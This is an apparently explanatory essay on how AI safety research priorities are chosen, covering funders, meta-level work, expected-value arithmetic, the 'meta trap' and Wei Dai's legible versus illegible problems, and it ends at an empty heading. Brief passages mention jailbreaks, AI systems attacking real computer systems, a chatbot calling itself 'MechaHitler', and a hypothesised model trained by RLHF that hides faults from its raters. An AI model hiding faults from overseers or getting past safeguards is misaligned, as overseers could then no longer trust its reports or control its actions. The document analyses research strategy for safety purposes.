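# Meta-level risk claims and the regress problem in choosing AI safety research priorities

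## Who chooses AI safety research and what counts as meta-level work

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it deals with the danger that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" (Open Philanthropy, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, 2025). Some people in the field think a main source of danger is how people choose among problems, or the problems they fail to see, rather than any single technical problem. This is a meta-level risk claim, and it usually comes with advice to put more effort into better judgment, theory or institutions, so that the technical effort goes to the right problems. The advice raises a regress problem, because somebody also has to choose how to improve choosing, then how to make that choice, and so on.

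The technical work comes in several kinds. Alignment research tries to give a system the aims its developers intend, mostly by changing how they train it. Interpretability research examines the inside of a trained model to find out how it produces its behaviour. Evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, and how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. Control research assumes that a model may be untrustworthy and looks for ways to use it safely anyway. Robustness research deals with attacks and unfamiliar conditions; *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and inputs unlike those used in training. Alongside this, governance researchers work on laws, standards and company rules.

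### Who decides what gets done

Philanthropic foundations fund much of the AI safety work done outside the AI companies, and Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives far more than any other. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

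Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small grants platform keeps up to date, gathers figures for thirteen funders.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expects to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
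| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Five smaller funders together | about $17M | about $53M |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion. Both totals are imprecise because many entries are best guesses and some dollars are counted twice when funders give to one another. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving is also higher than the organization's own figure, because Manifund adds up two whole funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Still, a tripling in one year is too large for double counting to explain.

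Very few people direct AI safety grant money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend safety grants, which makes each of them responsible for tens of millions of dollars a year. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving for another funder, called this a low-confidence estimate that took twenty minutes, and was arguing that more people should become grantmakers. Even if the true number were double, a small group's views about what matters would shape most of the independent research.

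AI safety funding may grow a great deal or shrink. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how badly safety funding would suffer if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that several of the biggest donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI.

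Laboratories decide separately which research to pay their own staff to do. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and toward problems it could help solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar move by Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read a model's text may catch less. Another was a run of incidents that needed investigation, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems.

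Companies also influence research by outsiders. Thinking Machines, an AI laboratory, offers researchers elsewhere up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) gives a non-exhaustive list of directions the company finds promising. Companies' own safety publications are also skewed toward certain topics. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted the leading companies' public safety papers by topic and found that 39% concerned better ways to use human feedback in training, a technique those companies also need for their products.

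Governments began funding AI safety on a large scale in 2023. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a hand-compiled record of 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, lists about $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and its predecessor, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA and $36.5 million for Canada's safety institute. It concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but government has probably lost that lead since. The record's totals for the main donors stop at 2024, and its government bodies total about $339 million, less than Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

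Researchers choose their own topics within these limits, and newcomers often choose from a list of projects. SPAR (2026), a programme that pairs beginners with experienced mentors, listed 137 projects in spring 2026. They included a detector for signs of deception inside a model and a study of how other industries' rules might inform the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, treats each such project as a mentor's bet on what the next researchers ought to learn.

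*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 3,813 safety papers in 2025, up from 351 in 2021. Technical safety makes up about 60% of the events it records for 2024 to 2026. Foundations and strategy, which includes broad thinking about global risk, the theory of agents and forecasting, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. These shares describe what the compiler collected, and the early period has only nine events, six of them in foundations and strategy. The later total is about ten times larger, so 6% of it is again five or six events. The number of recorded events in this category therefore stayed about the same while the total grew.

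Grant funding does not match the number of papers either. The same record lists only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, a field that produced about 657 papers in 2025, and $96.7 million for evaluations. Part of the gap is probably an artefact, since companies pay their interpretability teams directly and a list of grants would not include that spending. A change of priorities at a laboratory can therefore redirect a whole line of research without a decision by any grantmaker.

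### Object-level and meta-level work

Object-level work acts on a risk directly. The standard example is research on making an AI system behave as intended. Meta-level work is meant to improve how people choose, judge or organise object-level work. The distinction depends on the work's purpose, not its subject matter. Anthropic's interpretability team does object-level work when it looks for the cause of a model's misbehaviour, and meta-level work when it studies whether to continue its old agenda. People in the field use these terms loosely. Hazell, for example, calls the investigation of grants "object-level", presumably to distinguish it from managing the people who do it, but a grant investigation informs a choice about other people's research and so is meta-level.

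The most modest kind of meta-level work gathers facts for a particular choice. For example, when a funder is considering whether to enter an area, someone might spend a week finding out who works there and what they lack. Hazell reports that such shallow investigations can turn up exciting opportunities even at an organisation that has made grants for a decade, because there are many areas that staff had vaguely noticed but never seriously examined. The findings are useful for that choice and perhaps a few like it, and they go out of date.

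Improving methods of judgment is more ambitious, since a better method should help with many choices. Forecasting is the main example. People learn to put probabilities on future events, and others score them once the outcomes are known. Facts and methods can be hard to tell apart. One commenter on Chen's questions said that AI systems are now superhuman at forecasting, so funders could have them estimate the odds of a crash at Anthropic. The estimate would be a fact for one decision about reserves, while building and testing the forecaster would be work on method.

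Foundational theory is further from any decision. Its best-known branch, agent foundations, is the attempt to understand an idealised agent mathematically before anyone builds one. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* dates it to 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California turned to decision theory and related mathematics. Some of this research is intended as object-level work, because the researchers hope to use it to design a safe system. It is meta-level when the aim is to find out which problems are real or what makes a choice good.

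The remaining kind is institutional reform, which changes the rules under which people use their judgment rather than the judgment itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose part-time recommenders divide money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, split its main 2026 round into three tracks. It had expected one of them, the Freedom Track, to receive $2–4 million, but the track received $31.22 million. The head of the organisation that runs the process acknowledged confusion, delays and some recommended grants that never went through. The fund then created an advisory panel of outside organisations, with no power to decide. The newer Lightcone Commons has rebuilt much of the same process to take less of everyone's time and aims to run a round every month. Coefficient Giving has tried to remove a conflict of interest by donating, by default, its shares in the AI and biosecurity companies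 it invests in to a malaria charity, so that its policy grants cannot enrich it. Manifund describes all three changes, which are too recent for anyone to know whether they have led to better grants.

### Three claims that people run together

An argument for meta-level work often contains three claims that each need their own support: people choose badly, choosing badly is a main source of risk, and money should therefore move from object-level to meta-level work.

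Complaints that the field chooses badly are easy to find. According to *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, people broadly agree that research is not the most neglected career in AI safety, yet almost all entry programmes aim at researchers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed people in the field, who named a range of mistakes but emphasised different ones and reached no consensus. One of the most common was relying too much on theoretical argument, which makes the interviews hard to cite in favour of more foundational theory. Widespread dissatisfaction is some evidence that the field's choices are poor, but it gives little help in deciding where money should go when the critics disagree about what to change.

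A funder's mistake does almost no harm if the project it picks is nearly as good as the one it should have picked. Bad choices are a main source of risk only when the options differ a lot and people often pick the worse one.

Whether money should move depends on expected value, the average of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability. A project with a one in ten chance of saving 100 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 10 lives. That is higher than the expected value of a project certain to save 5, even though the first project will most likely save nobody. Some safety funders openly reason this way. In *Our grantmaking process*, ARM Fund accepts a high risk of failure where success could be very valuable, and compares its approach to that of a venture capital firm that hopes to profit from the few start-ups that succeed. In AI safety, the probabilities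 are nearly always someone's judgment, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate them.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and must pick one of two problems. If nobody acts, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Spending the whole sum on the right problem would lower that chance by 8 percentage points, compared with 2 for the wrong one. The staff cannot tell which is which and pick correctly half the time, so on average they remove 5 points and leave 5. Perfect choices would leave only 2. The staff's bad choices therefore account for three of the five remaining points, which makes them a main source of the risk.

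Now suppose someone offers the foundation a $20 million research programme on how to choose, which would raise its chance of picking the right problem from 50% to 55%. Assume that the remaining $80 million achieves four-fifths of the original reduction, or 6.4 points for the right problem and 1.6 for the wrong one. The expected reduction is then 0.55 × 6.4 + 0.45 × 1.6 = 4.24 points, compared with 5 without the programme, so the foundation would do better to keep guessing. The programme would have to raise the chance of a correct pick to about 71% to break even at that price.

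The verdict can change even if people choose just as badly as before. If the foundation had $1 billion, and spending the whole budget had the same effects as before, the same $20 million programme would take only a fiftieth of the money. The expected reduction would rise to about 5.2 points, and the programme would be worth buying. Its merit depends on what it costs, how much it improves the choice and how large a budget the choice governs. Calculating the value of information (the expected gain from learning something before choosing) requires estimates of all three.

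## The argument that better choices multiply the value of all later work

A funder that learns to choose projects a little better gets more from every dollar it spends afterwards. Most arguments for meta-level work start from this claim. They assume that projects differ greatly in value, that people now choose ones well below the best, that research can find the better ones, and that the people who control the money will act on the findings.

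The careers advice charity 80,000 Hours made an early version of this argument in *Global priorities research*. It said that causes differ widely in effectiveness and that people understand the differences poorly, so society will probably miss its best opportunities. It wanted more priorities research, which compares problems or projects to find where effort does the most good. At the time, only three major organisations did this work, on annual budgets under $2 million, while philanthropy and government aid spent hundreds of billions.

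80,000 Hours added that even a failed attempt would be useful, because people would then know not to try again. That is a fair point about a first attempt, but a weaker one about each later attempt. The charity also admitted that progress in such research is hard to recognise, and that it had a reason to be biased because its parent organisation did the research.

### How much the options differ

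The clearest evidence for large differences comes from global health, where researchers have tested many treatments in randomised trials. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Ben Todd describes the data that led him to co-found 80,000 Hours. The best treatments in the sample, such as childhood vaccination, did about 10 times as much good per dollar as the average and 60 times as much as the median. The analysis later turned out to contain mistakes that had inflated the top result, but after correction the top treatments stayed at the top and were still much better than average.

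Overestimates are most likely at the top of a list, because an option can rank highly either because it is good or because its value was overestimated. In health, further trials can distinguish the two. AI safety has no trials that can measure how many catastrophes were prevented, so an overestimate could go uncorrected for a long time.

It is also unclear how far the health figures apply to a choice among AI safety projects. Todd thinks work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as valuable as the best work in global health, because it receives far less money and the stakes are larger. That supports working on AI risk, but it does not show that one AI safety project is 100 times better than another. Brian Tomasik, a writer on effective charity, argued that charities differ in effectiveness by 10 to 100 times at most, and by much less within a single field.

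### Christiano's case for learning first

Paul Christiano, then a computer science graduate student at Berkeley and later the founder of the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2014 that priorities research should be funded ahead of the projects it would compare. He expected this research to make the merits of different projects much clearer. He would not have been surprised if the project he would pick ten years later did several times as much good as the one he would have picked then.

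A donor who believes this has a reason to wait. If $1 million earns 5% a year, it grows to about $1.63 million in ten years. If the donor's best guess about where to give is three times as good by then, the gift does almost five times as much good as it would have at the start. Christiano thought paying for faster learning might be better still, since few people were doing the research.

He considered several reasons to give immediately and found most of them weak. Good done today may lead to more good later, but he thought the benefits soon spread out and then grow only about as fast as the world economy, which grows more slowly than invested money. Today's problems may disappear, but he expected new technology to bring others at least as important. He took more seriously the worry that other careful donors would use up the best opportunities first, but replied that such donors cannot multiply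 quickly for long. If they began with 0.1% of all philanthropy and their share grew by 20% a year, they would control all of it within about 40 years.

None of this helps a donor whose money will no longer be useful after some date. If AI may cause a catastrophe within a few years, a gift delayed by ten years could arrive too late.

In *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research* (Christiano and Grace, 2014), Christiano said that in the very long run the best philanthropy could be ten or a hundred times as effective as philanthropy was then. He expected people to build up expertise slowly, by learning which questions to ask, whom to hire and how to combine conflicting opinions, rather than through a sudden discovery. He said his views came largely from a priori reasoning, which made him hesitant to speak with authority.

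Grace asked about the claim that funders ignore this kind of research. Christiano replied that the main obstacle was its quality, and that funders would allocate at least a few million dollars a year based on good arguments, whatever their conclusions. If that meant $5 million, a 10% improvement would be worth $500,000 a year, enough to pay a small team. The same improvement would be worth $100 million on the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. This growth in funding has probably strengthened Christiano's argument more than any research finding since.

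Christiano's prediction is now more than ten years old and can be roughly checked. Todd reports that 80,000 Hours changed its views several times over 15 years, starting with global health and ending with AI. If AI work is 100 times as valuable, the charity's best guess improved by far more than Christiano suggested. But that estimate comes from the same people who changed their minds, and nobody has independently measured how much good AI safety work has done.

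### Better institutions

Someone could help large institutions make better decisions instead of telling donors which projects are best. 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions* recommends this for government agencies, powerful companies and organisations that handle risky technology. These institutions affect so much that a small improvement could be worth a great deal. If an agency spends $10 billion a year and better procedures make its spending 1% more effective, the gain is worth $100 million a year.

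80,000 Hours' *New problem profile*, which announced the original version, used the 2003 invasion of Iraq as its example. The American government relied on an intelligence judgment that Iraq "highly probably" had weapons of mass destruction, a phrase that readers could interpret in different ways. One remedy is forecasting, which replaces such phrases with numbers. Others include prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and the Delphi method, which collects experts' answers over several rounds to help them reach agreement. 80,000 Hours also includes changes to how governments and companies work, such as OpenAI's attempt to put a non-profit board in charge of its commercial arm.

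Confidence in this version has fallen. Moss, Clayton and Green recall that 80,000 Hours placed institutional decision-making among the most pressing problems in 2017. They later started an initiative to make the area clear enough for confident advice on grants and careers. 80,000 Hours still thinks the area may be very valuable, and guesses that only 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the ideas it likes best. However, the people it consulted disagreed a lot about which ideas are best. It also doubts that institutions will adopt a better method if its benefits are hard to demonstrate.

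This is a smaller obstacle in AI safety grantmaking, because few people recommend the grants. A researcher with a useful finding could talk to most of them. Persuading a government department to change how it makes decisions takes much longer, and a new minister may reverse the change.

Another objection, from 80,000 Hours, is that someone who thinks climate change is the most important problem might do more good by working on it than by studying the biases that make governments neglect it. Such comparisons are hard to make in general. According to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours took institutional decision-making and priorities research off its ranked list partly because it had never known how to rank them against the problems they are meant to help solve. It still considers them very important, and describes its own strategy as meta-level.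 The leverage argument has the same problem, because nobody can say what better decisions about AI are worth without first estimating how much good the resulting work would do.

### Better tools

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, wants to use AI itself to improve decisions. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that certain AI tools could help people get through the dangers of rapid AI progress, and that these tools are worth building sooner than the market would build them. Their concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

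Some of the tools, such as forecasting systems, fact-checkers and aids to moral reasoning, would help people understand their situation. Others would help them cooperate. An automated negotiator could search for agreements that all sides prefer, and an AI inspector could check treaty compliance without leaking countries' secrets. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also include tools against particular dangers, such as systems that automate alignment research. These are object-level, so their essay is only partly an argument for meta-level work.

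They suggest several ways to bring a tool into use sooner. Someone who wants an AI adviser that catches serious mistakes could collect examples of past mistakes to train it on. A good test of negotiating skill would give developers a target and a way to train towards it. Sometimes the AI is already good enough, but a poor interface or a lack of trust keeps people from using it. As companies automate more research, how they divide computing power among applications will also matter. People can start on most of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires wide agreement.

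Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that the market will build valuable tools before long. They expect outsiders to speed up the most obviously profitable ones by a few weeks or months at best, though they might speed up others by years. They think months can matter because a protective tool might then arrive before the danger it guards against.

How much small speed-ups matter depends on how likely a protective tool is to arrive close in time to the danger it addresses. Suppose a system for verifying treaties could arrive at any time from two years before a dangerous capability to two years after it, with every date equally likely. Bringing the system forward by three months changes which comes first in 3 of those 48 months, or about 6% of cases. In the rest, the system would have been in time anyway or still comes too late. A 6% chance of preventing a disaster would be well worth a modest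 project, but it is less than the phrase "even small speed-ups could be crucial" may suggest.

They conclude that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should focus on this now, and that more than half might reasonably do so later. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* draws heavily on their essay but calls for only a few hundred people. One reason for caution is that companies may build the tools anyway. The work could also speed up dangerous AI, and a group with much better forecasts than its rivals might use them to seize power. 80,000 Hours expects the tools to do more good than harm because it thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation, and few from malice. It also wants many people to have the tools, so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage.

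Christiano and Forethought both appeal to leverage, but they give opposite advice about waiting. Christiano thought a donor lost little by waiting to learn more, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a delay of even months could be harmful. Anyone who agrees with Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would see little value in a research programme that takes decades to mature.

### Whether AI safety researchers have chosen badly

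All these arguments assume that people now choose poorly. A 2026 exchange on the forum LessWrong gives some idea of how true that is in AI safety. Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wished the typical safety researcher would take on more ambitious problems, and thanked those whose ambitious projects had not worked out. He thought jobs and funding discouraged ambitious work.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control, thought that mechanistic interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer models had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse, and wished that people had either been more pragmatic or made more careful claims about their progress.

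Shlegeris was glad that some people, including the Alignment Research Center, had tried ambitious work, but he could not think of an ambitious direction he wanted the field to encourage more. Braun named several he considered valuable, including agent foundations, the theory of deep learning and some interpretability. So although both think many researchers have worked on the wrong things, they would move those researchers to different work.

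They disagreed about funders too. Braun said that ambitious proposals are hard to judge because they usually lack good short-term milestones, while Shlegeris doubted that funding was biased against such proposals. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving joined in and counted about $40 million in grants over the previous year to people using mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. The grantmaker did not think this settled the matter, and wanted to spend more.

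Leading interpretability researchers share some of Shlegeris's disappointment. When Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction, Smith and colleagues wrote that ambitious interpretability had made less progress than they had hoped, both in their own work and in other people's. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Nanda had once thought interpretability had a low chance of enormous success, and now thought it had a high chance of moderate success.

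Nanda's earlier view makes it harder to call the original choice a mistake. A long shot will usually disappoint, even if it was the best choice available. To show that people chose badly, a critic has to establish that they should have known the odds were worse, or that they passed over something better at the time. Shlegeris's point about opportunity cost is a claim of the second kind, but nobody in the exchange tried to estimate what the alternatives would have achieved.

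Interpretability accounts for roughly a sixth of the safety papers that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts for 2025. If papers are a fair guide to effort, and this effort did half as much good as the same effort elsewhere in the field, then the field lost about a twelfth, or 8%, of what it could have achieved. That would be worth recovering, but it is far less than the tenfold gains in the leverage argument. Those gains would require finding work many times better than the field's average and moving a large share of researchers into it. The exchange produced no candidate that both Braun and Shlegeris wanted to expand.

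Other participants doubted that good judgment about research is easy to spread. One said the people he would trust to assess ambitious proposals were the same 10 to 20 people he wished were doing everything else. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had tried to teach this kind of judgment, and he thought the results were mixed. Another participant thought the attempt had failed because nobody could tell whether the trainees were getting better.

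The interpretability teams did eventually change course, after years of trying the work and seeing where it fell short. Christiano had made an exception for object-level work of this kind. He wanted donors to pay for projects that taught people something, and had little interest in scaling up programmes that merely worked.

### The meta trap

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. By 2015 it had many organisations that recruited, advised or raised money from other people. Peter Hurford, who donated to some of them, had once joked about a club whose only activity was recruiting new members. He later warned that the movement could fall into a "meta trap", in which it grows skilled at supporting itself and stops producing direct results.

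He also objects, more generally, that every extra step adds another chance of failure. Hurford had funded a version of a plan in which an employee would find volunteer mentors, who would advise new university groups, which would attract students, who would later donate to effective charities. The plan might raise far more for those charities than a direct donation would provide, but it could also fail at any step and raise nothing.

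Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an independent 70% chance of working. The chance that all five work is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the plan achieves nothing when any step fails, its success must do about six times as much good (1 / 0.17 ≈ 6) as a direct project that is certain to succeed to match that project's expected value.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that all five work | Gain needed to break even |
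|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 32 times |
| 60% | 8% | 13 times |
| 70% | 17% | 6 times |
| 80% | 33% | 3 times |
| 90% | 59% | 1.7 times |

Few people can tell whether a step has a 60% or a 70% chance of working, yet the difference doubles the gain that the plan needs. Anyone who wants to defend or attack a long plan can do so by slightly changing its assumptions.

Direct projects can fail too, so a fair comparison counts only the extra steps. If a funder pays for a study of which safety research to support, the researchers must reach a correct conclusion, the funder must believe it, and the funder must then change its grants. After that, the money faces the same risks as any other grant for safety research. If each of the three extra steps has a 70% chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is about 34%. To break even, a $1 million study must therefore produce an improvement worth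 about $2.9 million in ordinary grants if they all succeed. It could do that by doubling the value of $2.9 million in grants, or by making $29 million in grants 10% better. That would be easy for a funder with a budget of $1 billion but may be impossible for a small foundation.

Hurford did not want people to abandon meta-level work. He proposed that plans further from their results get more scrutiny and that more members of the movement have a substantial stake in direct work. He aimed to split his own donations equally between meta-level and direct work.

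Ben Todd replied that everyone already agreed the movement should not do only meta-level work, and that the useful question was whether it did too much or too little. He estimated that less than 5% of the movement's resources went to meta-level work and guessed that 10–20% would be right. Hurford's even split, applied to the whole movement, would have meant a tenfold increase. A commenter who added up organisations' budgets also got about 5%. The commenter also noted that in a 2014 survey of the movement about 20% of donations, by number, went to meta-level groups, so the committed members whom Hurford met probably did favour such work more than donors at large.

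Todd also noticed that Hurford's definition left out priorities research. Hurford was mainly worried about groups that promote effective altruism in general and hope that their recruits will later do something useful. A group that studies which problems matter has less reason to grow for the sake of growing, but its reports still depend on a chain of later steps to produce any result.

Todd's strongest evidence was past performance. Many meta-level charities could show that they had moved more than ten dollars for every dollar they spent, well above the sixfold gain in the example. A ratio measured afterwards already accounts for failures along the way, so it would be wrong to discount it again for steps that have succeeded. But charities that fail early seldom publish a ratio, so the published ratios probably overstate how well the whole group performed.

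In *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, Shah (2016) gave more reasons to distrust these figures, although he worked mostly on meta-level projects and thought most such charities should get more money. If each organisation in a chain overestimates its effect, the errors multiply, so five overestimates of 20% make the final figure about two and a half times the true value. Organisations at each step can also choose poor targets. A university group that counts pledges to give to charity might collect them with free food and social pressure, and many of the students might soon abandon their pledges.

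Average results can also mislead a donor who wants to know the effect of giving one more dollar. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, claimed a return of 104 to 1, or 6 to 1 on its pessimistic estimate. Extra money usually goes to a charity's least effective activities, and Shah would not have been surprised if that money failed to pay for itself on the pessimistic assumptions. Todd answered that small organisations often become more efficient as they grow, and Shah conceded that this effect could be much larger.

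Several organisations may also claim credit for the same result. Shah imagined five that each spend $1,000 on influencing Alice, who then does an extra $2,000 worth of good. If all five were needed to persuade her, each can correctly report a return of two to one, even though together they spent $5,000 to get $2,000. Todd agreed that credit can add up to more than 100%, but wanted a detailed case that these problems actually occur. In AI safety, a forecasting group and a priorities researcher could easily both claim credit for the same change in a funder's grants.

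### When the steps depend on each other

The 17% figure assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. But the same people often carry out several steps, and a capable team is likely to do well at all of them. Suppose half the teams succeed at each step 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 70%, but the chance that all five steps succeed rises to about 40%. The plan then needs a gain of two and a half times to break even, instead of six.

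Dependence between steps can also lower the chance that the whole plan works to below 17%, if what helps one step succeed makes the next more likely to fail. For example, a priorities researcher who takes three years to reach the right answer may publish after the funder has committed its money, while a quick and careless report arrives in time.

Shah pointed out that many meta-level organisations help several groups at once, so at least one group is very likely to achieve something. If an organisation has a 70% chance of being useful and supports ten groups, each with four further steps that have a 70% chance of success, the chance that at least one group succeeds is about 66%. Each group still has only a 17% chance of success, so supporting ten of them reduces the risk that all of them fail but does not raise the expected value of supporting each one.

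A funder who pays for one step at a time can stop at the first failure. If each of the five steps costs $1 million, this cuts average spending from $5 million to about $2.8 million and lowers the gain needed from six times to a little over three. It works only if the funder can recognise a failure. Some failures are obvious within months, such as mentors not signing up or nobody reading a report. A wrong conclusion about which research matters most could go unnoticed for years, and the funder would keep paying for the steps that follow from it.

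## The argument that the gravest problems go unseen

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, worries about AI dangers that leaders do not notice or cannot understand, and thinks solving the ones they do understand can make matters worse. He made this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a short essay that prompted a long discussion on LessWrong.

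Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI, or let others release it, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders and policymakers may well allow the release without a solution. Dai acknowledges that most problems fall in between, but uses two categories to keep the argument simple.

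If leaders are delaying a release until a legible problem is solved, solving it brings the release forward. That leaves less time to work on the illegible problems, which do not delay release. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to reduce existential risk and may even increase it, much as work on making AI more capable does. Work on illegible problems does not bring the release forward. Making an illegible problem legible would lead leaders to wait for its solution too, and Dai considers this almost as good as solving the problem. He also ranks it above working on the problem directly, because a researcher is unlikely to solve an obscure problem and then get developers to adopt the solution while they see no need for it.

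Suppose an AI will cause a catastrophe unless developers first solve two problems, one legible and one illegible. The legible one will take ten years, and leaders will release the AI as soon as they have the solution. A few researchers work on the illegible one and have a 5% chance of solving it each year. The chance that they succeed in time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Extra effort could change this chance in several ways.

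| Result of the extra effort | Release | Chance of solving the illegible problem in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | 40% |
| Legible problem solved two years sooner | Year 8 | 34% |
| Yearly chance of solving the illegible problem rises to 6% | Year 10 | 46% |
| Illegible problem becomes legible | After both solutions | 100% |

The last row assumes that leaders come to understand the problem, but an attempt to explain it to them may fail. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, the overall chance of a solution in time is 46%, the same as for direct work. Dai's ranking therefore holds in this example only if the attempt's chance of success is above 10%.

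Once a problem becomes legible, further work on it can do harm if other problems remain illegible, and Dai wants organisations to be ready to switch to other problems when that happens. One commenter replied that problems usually become legible gradually. People may understand a problem because researchers are working on it, so stopping early could leave it half understood.

### Whether leaders wait for solutions

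Many commenters on Dai's essay doubted that leaders would hold back an AI because of a known problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competition would make companies release an AI even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third blamed software companies' habit, formed when they stopped selling physical discs, of releasing products early and then fixing the faults users find.

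In the example, suppose that leaders who do not wait will release the AI in year 8, whatever its state. Without extra effort, the legible problem is still unsolved then and a catastrophe is certain. If extra effort solves it by year 8, there is a 34% chance of avoiding one. The effort therefore raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by 34 percentage points if leaders do not wait and lowers it by about 6 if they do. It does more harm than good only if leaders are at least 84% likely to wait. A less dangerous legible problem lowers this threshold, to about 51% if leaving the problem unsolved would cause a catastrophe only one time in five.

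Dai replied that his argument still works if "legible" problems are replaced by problems that are likely to delay a release. As examples, he thought xAI would hold back a model it considered too "woke", and that most companies would hold back one that said it wanted to exterminate humanity or that helped terrorists build biological weapons on request. Much safety research concerns none of these problems, so the revised argument is an objection to less work than the original seemed to be. It is also harder to test, since a problem that does not delay a release no longer counts against it.

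Leaders' present behaviour may be a poor guide to what they will do later. As one participant noted, current models are not dangerous enough for a careless release to cause a catastrophe, and leaders might take more care with models that are. The example of xAI and the Pentagon therefore weakens Dai's premise without refuting it.

Even leaders who take a problem seriously may not delay a release because of it. Dai had said that his argument grew out of his unease at hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter thought this a bad example because, without Carlsmith's help, the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast. Research can also delay a release by showing how bad a known problem is. Another commenter mentioned studies in which attacks on models' safeguards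 keep succeeding, which give policymakers a reason for caution.

### Easier problems as preparation for harder ones

Dai's essay also discusses a point Paul Christiano made in an earlier dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. RLHF made AI systems more useful, and critics thought it had sped up the race to build them. As Dai restates it, Christiano's reply was that some of the less legible problems can't be solved until more legible ones are. On this view, researchers who want to align an AI more capable than its overseers must first learn to align the AIs they already have, and they learned some of the necessary skills by working on RLHF.

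In the example, work that brings the release forward by two years does no net harm if it also raises the yearly chance of solving the illegible problem from 5% to about 6.2%. That is a modest requirement if working on one problem prepares researchers for the other. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. If so, almost any useful lesson from that work would have made up for the lost time. Some of his critics thought the effect was much larger, because they credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and the investment that followed.

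Dai questions whether the two kinds of work are so closely connected, and whether the methods Christiano had in mind will succeed. He would also ask Christiano whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Practice with RLHF probably does little to help answer questions that no human rating can settle, such as what makes a future good.

One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* had a different complaint about RLHF, that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. For instance, a model trained to please its raters might learn to hide faults they would otherwise have noticed. On this view, the research does harm even if it doesn't affect the release date. The commenter was still suspicious of Dai's reasoning, because it condemns a plainly good improvement on the grounds that other people will respond badly. Dai answered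 that the usual case against making AI more capable also depends on how people respond, since a capable AI does no damage until someone releases it too early or fails to secure it.

### Whether the problems stay hidden

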